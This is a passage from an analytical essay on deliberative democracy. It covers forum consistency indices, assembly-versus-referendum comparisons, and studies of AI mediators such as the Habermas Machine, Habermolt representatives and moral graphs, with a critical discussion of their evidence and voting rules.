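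The best predictor was *group building*, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. In the data that *How Deliberation Happens* provides for each forum, the average change rises with every level:

| Group building | Forums | Average change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 1 | −0.13 |
| Introductions | 3 | 0.04 |
| Briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | 0.13 |
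| Members work out their own rules | 10 | 0.20 |
| Own rules and mindfulness training | 1 | 0.24 |

The organizers of most forums didn't assign group building at random, so organizers who did more of it may also have been better at other things. Two of the levels have only one forum each.

Longer forums did no better. On average, the ten three-day forums gained 0.16 and the five four-day forums gained 0.19, but the four-day figure falls to 0.10 without Queensland. Niemeyer and colleagues had expected length to help but found no positive effect after allowing for other differences. None of the forums lasted more than four days, so this is not evidence about assemblies that meet for months.

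Several of these forums partly repeated others. Energy Futures held forums in three Australian states, and the index rose from 0.25 to 0.48 in Western Australia, from 0.24 to 0.47 in New South Wales and from 0.28 to 0.62 in Victoria. These results suggest that deliberation can make different groups more consistent in much the same way. But groups with similar scores could still favour different energy policies, so their conclusions also need to be compared directly.

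Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums on climate protection, for a total of 22 forums and 427 participants. The average rise was large, at 0.89 standard deviations. Fourteen forums had a statistically significant rise, five had a rise that could be due to chance, two had a fall that could be due to chance, and one had a significant fall. Veri and Niemeyer then looked for combinations of conditions that went with a small rise or none, and found two:

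- The participants had a personal or professional stake in the issue, and their conclusions were likely to influence the decision.
- The forum lasted less than three days, did little group building and ended in a vote, and its conclusions were unlikely to have much direct influence.

Valsamoggia in Italy is an example of the second. The organizers of this two-day forum improvised a vote, and the index fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Veri and Niemeyer think the vote turned the discussion into a contest between fixed positions. Among ordinary citizens, longer forums did seem to help when they came with a lot of group building, no vote and little influence on the decision.

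These explanations are tentative. The analysis covers only 22 forums but uses six conditions, which have 64 possible combinations even if each is treated as yes or no. No forum combined a vote with extensive group building, so the harm might come from voting or from the lack of such preparation. If voting is the problem, that is a difficulty for juries and assemblies, which usually need some way to settle what they recommend.

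### Consistent and wrong

A rise in the index is some evidence that people have thought about how their reasons relate to their preferences. Conformity would often lower it, because people who give in to the group on policy without changing their reasons become less consistent. Niemeyer and colleagues also point out that participants answer in private, and that even pairs who still disagree tend to move towards the diagonal.

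But Ben could also have become consistent by keeping his preference for 18 and changing his view of the statements until he agreed with Cleo about young people's immaturity. The index would have risen by the same amount. A rise in the index therefore doesn't show whether someone followed his reasons to a conclusion or found reasons for a conclusion he already held.

A shared bias can also leave the index unchanged. If a briefing wrongly states that hardly any sixteen-year-olds vote where they are allowed to, everyone may believe it and adjust their preferences to match, so the group would be consistent but misinformed.

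A group may become more consistent by losing members. In an Australian forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics left once they realized that their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that the remaining members reasoned better afterwards. The sceptics' departure also made the group a worse guide to what the whole public would think.

A low score doesn't prove bad reasoning either. Two people might agree on 29 of 30 statements about abortion, covering medicine, law and the treatment of women, and disagree only on whether a fetus has the same right to life as its mother. That disagreement alone could reasonably lead them to rank every policy in opposite orders. They would then score as highly inconsistent on the index, even if both had reached their A*s.

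In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), who developed the idea behind the index, argue that the results of deliberation are better to the extent that people have taken all the relevant considerations into account. They don't claim that deliberation finds the right decision. Their standard is reasonable for a discussion, but the participants decide what is relevant, and a consideration none of them has heard of can't affect their score.

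### Comparing assemblies with referendums

Some assemblies make recommendations that the whole electorate later votes on. If the referendum were a test of whether the assembly was right, Ireland's assembly on abortion would look like a success. Its 99 randomly chosen members considered the issue over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the constitution's near-total ban unchanged, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the ban.

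The referendum was about whether to remove the ban, so its 66.4% is better compared with the assembly's 87% than with the 64%, which came from a different question. The assembly's figure was about 21 points higher, but both majorities were on the same side. They could have agreed because the assembly had found out what the public would think on reflection. But many voters may have favoured change before the assembly met, in which case an ordinary opinion poll could have predicted the result. Some voters may also have followed the assembly's advice, so the two results may not be independent.

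In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 members spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems. It voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39.1%.

If a referendum measured the assembly's accuracy, the same recommendation would have been right in 2005 and wrong in 2009. The 60% rule does not change this, since it determined whether the proposal passed, not how many people supported it. Most voters had also spent far less time on electoral systems than the assembly's members, so a mismatch might show only that voters had not gone through the same process.

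The assembly's near-unanimity is also hard to interpret. Niemeyer and colleagues note that members came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus, because a united assembly would have more influence on the referendum. Some of the 146 may therefore have had doubts they would have expressed in a private questionnaire.

A mismatch can also arise because voters face a different proposal from the one the assembly made. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care. Both followed recommendations from an assembly on gender equality, but the government wrote its own wording. We can't tell from the votes whether people rejected the assembly's ideas or the government's version of them.

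Events after a referendum can be a better test, at least of an assembly's factual beliefs. Ireland changed its law, so researchers can compare what the witnesses and members expected with what followed. British Columbia kept its old voting system, so nobody can check whether the assembly was right about how the proposed one would have worked there.

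## AI systems that draft or represent a group's common ground

A citizens' assembly has to agree on a text, and its members' opinions can get lost in the drafting, as they did in the Scottish jury that was most hostile to windfarms. AI mediators take over the drafting, and in other designs AI systems deliberate in people's place.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which its developers named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It works like this:

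1. Five people who never talk to one another get the same question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion, which is about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times, which gives the group several statements to choose from.
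5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticizes the favourite. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the original favourite and the best revision.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The developers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings.

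Participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so just because they had put effort into criticizing the first one, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. After writing their criticisms, these participants ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the criticisms. They ranked that version's statements higher, so the criticisms did help the machine write statements that people liked more. The experiments stopped after one round of criticism, so they can't show whether further rounds would improve the statements, or whether the group's favourite would eventually stop changing.

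### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues also formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of criticism. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

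The machine's statements were longer than the mediators', averaging 126 words to 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters saw no difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

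The machine therefore did somewhat better than amateurs with a little training. A professional mediator might have beaten it, especially one who could talk to the participants.

### How opinions moved

Participants rated their own positions before and after each session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, agreement rose by 6 to 9 points on average, about as much as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion.

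In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise. These people didn't discuss the opinions, so the result doesn't show that the machine brings people together better than a conversation would. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on AI, since members' views converged similarly when their group preferred the human mediator's statement.

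The convergence favoured the larger side. In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in about 30% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. The revised group statements, however, gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of members. Tessler and colleagues estimated this weight by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. The weight probably rose because the people who disliked the first statement most had the most to criticize.

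Participants gave their final ratings as soon as the session ended, and Tessler and colleagues did not report whether participants still endorsed the statements weeks or months later. Most of the opinion changes in America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas, had faded after ten months, and changes made in 15 minutes may not last any longer.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. All the groups considered the same nine questions. On five of these, opinions across the groups tended to move in the same direction:

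| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two questions and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

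These results are the closest the experiments come to testing whether separate runs agree. But groups can move in the same direction without reaching the same answer. If one group goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.6 to 0.8, they are still as far apart as before. To measure agreement, researchers would have to compare the groups' final positions and check whether one group would endorse another's statement.

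All the groups also used the same AI mediator, so a slant in its statements could have moved them all in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were more likely to adopt it, and found no significant link, which is some evidence against a slant. But if the mediator had left the same argument about prisons out of every group's statements, the check could not have detected the omission, because the groups would not have differed in this respect. A second assembly with a mediator built on a different model would be a better test.

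The assembly also left out expert witnesses and briefing materials. In the Scottish juries, most of the change in opinion came on the day jurors heard the witnesses. A group that uses the Habermas Machine has only the knowledge its members bring, and the machine does not check their facts.

### What people endorse and what they would think on reflection

The Habermas Machine aims for a statement that people will endorse now. This differs from their full-consideration attitudes (A*) in at least two ways.

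People can endorse a statement because it is vague. Five group members with A*s of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on votes at sixteen might all warmly endorse the statement that young people deserve a real say in their future and that schools should prepare them for it. The statement would score well, but it leaves open whether sixteen-year-olds should vote.

Participants' reports are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. In 60% of discussions in one of the main experiments, participants said their view had not changed. In 67%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least 27% of discussions, a participant kept the same view but preferred the group's wording. The machine may have expressed these people's views better than they could in five minutes, or its statements may have been loose enough to fit several views.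 The outside raters judged the machine more informative than the human mediators, which is evidence against extreme vagueness, at least in groups of five.

The other problem is that the statement can omit relevant research that nobody in the group has heard of. More rounds of criticism might bring the statement closer to what the members already think, and perhaps to what they can work out from one another's objections, but they would not supply the missing research.

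Tessler and colleagues do not claim to have found anyone's A*. They suggest that people may endorse a statement because a fair process produced it, even when they don't fully agree with it. Proceduralists would accept this as a reason to respect the outcome, but it makes endorsement an even weaker guide to what people would think on reflection.

### Whether Habermas would want a consensus machine

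Tessler and colleagues chose the name because Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Some philosophers and political theorists think the team misread him. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) argues that AI can benefit deliberation, but that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the resulting agreement and about moral inclusivity. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as saying that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which requires people to reach their own understanding through communication.

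Palomo Hernández makes a similar argument in more detail in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions. Discussion requires this openness, but it can go well and still end in disagreement. The Habermas Machine is instead designed to produce agreement. Its users never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it, and the machine fits its statements to their preferences without giving them a shared discussion in which to form those preferences.

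*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the machine's developers, defines common ground more broadly, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. A mediator could write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and the members could use this as the agenda for their next discussion. The paper also describes the statements as proposals that people can revise or reject.

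This shows that a mediator doesn't have to hide disagreement, but it doesn't fully answer Palomo Hernández's objection. The machine still selects statements by how highly it expects people to rank them, so it will choose an honest description of a dispute only if it expects people to prefer that to a pleasant generality. Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the value conflicts the group has not resolved. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

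A map of disagreement is also more useful to someone who wants to estimate A*, since people may still disagree after full consideration. The complaint that participants never argue with one another is harder to address by changing the output, because the participants would need to talk to each other.

### Which statement should win

The Habermas Machine picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement always wins, however much the minority dislikes it. The weight that minorities had in Tessler and colleagues' experiments was an average across many groups, so the minority in any particular group is not guaranteed any weight.

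*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the statements that no subset of the group can block. A subset that makes up a share t of the group can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it, so larger subsets need fewer preferred alternatives.

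In a small example, three supporters and two opponents of votes at sixteen rank four statements:

| Statement | Three supporters | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the age for all elections now | 1st | 4th |
| Lower it for local elections first, then review | 2nd | 3rd |
| Improve civic education before deciding | 3rd | 2nd |
| Keep the age at 18 | 4th | 1st |

Under the Schulze method, "all elections now" wins because three of the five people prefer it to every alternative, and the two opponents' rankings cannot change that result.

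Under the proportional veto, the two opponents are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they agree that more than 60% of the statements are better. They prefer three of the four, or 75%, to "all elections now", so they can block it. The three supporters need to prefer more than 40% of the statements, so they can block "keep the age at 18" and also "civic education", to which they prefer two of the four. "Local elections first" is the only statement in the core because no group can block it. The supporters prefer only one statement to it, the opponents prefer only two, and no supporter and opponent agree on anything better.

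This protection depends on which statements the machine drafts. Suppose it writes seven slightly different versions of "all elections now" and one version of each other proposal. The opponents now prefer only three of the ten statements to their favourite among the seven versions, so they can't block it. The supporters prefer all seven versions, 70% of the list, to "local elections first", so they can block that compromise. One of the seven versions wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

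The Schulze method avoids this problem because identical copies of a statement don't affect the result. But ignoring copies can harm a minority too. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins under Schulze. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if they prefer every neutral statement to it.

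A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues define the guarantee in terms of how likely the model is to produce each one. They also allow a small margin of error, ε, and prove that an algorithm can find a suitable statement from a sample of statements and people's preferences about them. The required sample grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many samples. No algorithm can do substantially better in every case. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but they did much less well when they were poorly tuned to the population.

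Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose a source of statements that the voters broadly accept. Having the model write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters would make the guarantee fairer, but it would still protect only people's present rankings. If the opponents of votes at sixteen have misunderstood the evidence, the rule protects their mistaken ranking as much as it would a considered one.

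### Mediation for a thousand people

Fishkin has argued that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Tessler and colleagues suggest in a 2026 paper that AI could ease this conflict. A language model can read thousands of opinions, which no human mediator could do, but the experiments only included groups of at most five people.

They expect new problems in larger groups. Optimizing for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and people would struggle to check whether a statement reflected 1,000 opinions or included some the model had made up. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. Participants could correct such mistakes if they saw the predictions. Some people might also exaggerate their opinions to influence the result.

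Tessler and colleagues propose making the process easier to check by seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

With a majoritarian rule, this arrangement could give a small minority control. Six people can decide a table's statement, six tables can decide a cluster's, and six clusters can decide the result. In the worst case, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents could get their way against the other 784. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, but seating by neighbourhood might not.

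The developers also suggest that AI could supply information, which the original machine did not do. It could answer participants' questions, correct false claims or help people express their views before the group's discussion. This would address some omissions that the group's own criticism can't reveal. But an assistant that chooses which facts to present has the same influence as whoever writes a briefing, and if everyone uses the same assistant, its errors will bias them all in the same way.

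### Representatives that deliberate for people

Mediation still takes up people's time. Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, built and studied, removes most of that cost by giving each user an AI representative:

1. The representative interviews the user and records what it learns in a written memory, which the user can edit.
2. At regular intervals, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient.
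3. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements that other representatives have proposed, and may add its own.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner, and the system recalculates the result whenever somebody adds a statement or changes a ranking.
5. A weekly email shows the user one thing that the representative has done, chosen because it seems likely to misrepresent them. The user can correct it.

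Users can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before their representative takes part.

When Low and colleagues studied the site, its 159 representatives had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. To judge whether these opinions reflected individual users, the researchers measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, with 1 meaning that two texts have the same meaning. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. Representatives with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

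This is probably because the representatives were partly giving the language model's usual answer instead of their users' views. The comparison is not conclusive, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have more unusual views. Similarity is also an indirect measure of fidelity, because users may really agree with one another, and varied opinions could still misrepresent everyone.

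Corrections by users would be more direct evidence, but only 8 of the 91 users with a representative hosted on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. A correction also changes only the representative's memory and future contributions, so any similar mistakes in earlier deliberations remain.

Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each representative's user would prefer the statement to one that a single model had written directly from all the opinions. They also rated how specific it was as a policy, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Three of the methods scored as follows:

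| Method | Preferred to the single draft, GPT / Claude | Specificity, GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single draft with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Habermolt's method ranked first on representation, but its statements gave little more than a general direction. Low and colleagues conclude that more specific statements are harder to make representative, because a specific proposal gives people more to reject. This fits the worry that selecting statements by endorsement favors vague ones. But the two judges, Claude and GPT, differed enormously over the specific draft. Claude rated it almost as representative as Habermolt's statement and much more specific, so the tradeoff may be weaker than GPT's rating suggests. No humans judged whether the statements represented them.

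Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2025, under which a representative should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. Even this could miss a lot of misrepresentation, because one bad representative among 54 will rarely change the winner. If all 54 lean towards the same model's opinions, however, they easily could. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of users to write their own opinions and rankings before seeing their representatives' versions, and then compare the two.

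Even a faithful representative would report what its user thinks now. Deliberation is supposed to help people move beyond their present views, but Habermolt's users are absent while it happens. Low and colleagues say they can't tell whether users change their minds after reading the results. They also did not test whether users endorse the statements later, or whether a second set of representatives for the same users would reach the same result.

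### Asking which values are wiser

Another design, the *moral graph*, asks people directly about improvement. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman described it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Theirs was one of ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to participate in AI. Moats and Ganguly review that programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025).

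A chatbot first asks a participant how an AI should respond in a particular situation, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. It keeps asking questions until it identifies what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to in such a situation, then summarizes this as a value. One participant's value might be to help the girl think through her own beliefs, and another's to help her find someone she trusts to talk to.

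Participants then read short stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that situation. In that situation, an AI should follow the values the arrows lead to.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They measured fidelity by asking participants whether the process represented them well, and 89% felt that it did. About the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

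The moral graph is closer to idealized reflection than a vote on statements is, because people say which changes they would regard as progress. It resembles Christiano's proposal that people approve small steps instead of judging a distant endpoint. Both have the same weakness, because people can approve changes that lead away from A*.

The stories may also introduce error, because a language model writes them and a good story can make almost any change look like growth. Researchers could check this by showing some participants a story in which someone moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. If most people call both changes wise, their answers reflect the storytelling more than the values.

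A longer study could test whether the arrows predict how people's values change. Researchers could interview the same participants again after two years, without reminding them of the graph, and look at those whose values had changed. If 60 out of 80 had moved in the direction of the arrows, the graph would have captured something about how people's values develop. The researchers would still need to ask what had changed these people's minds, because 60 people who had all watched the same television series would be much weaker evidence than 60 who had changed for different reasons.
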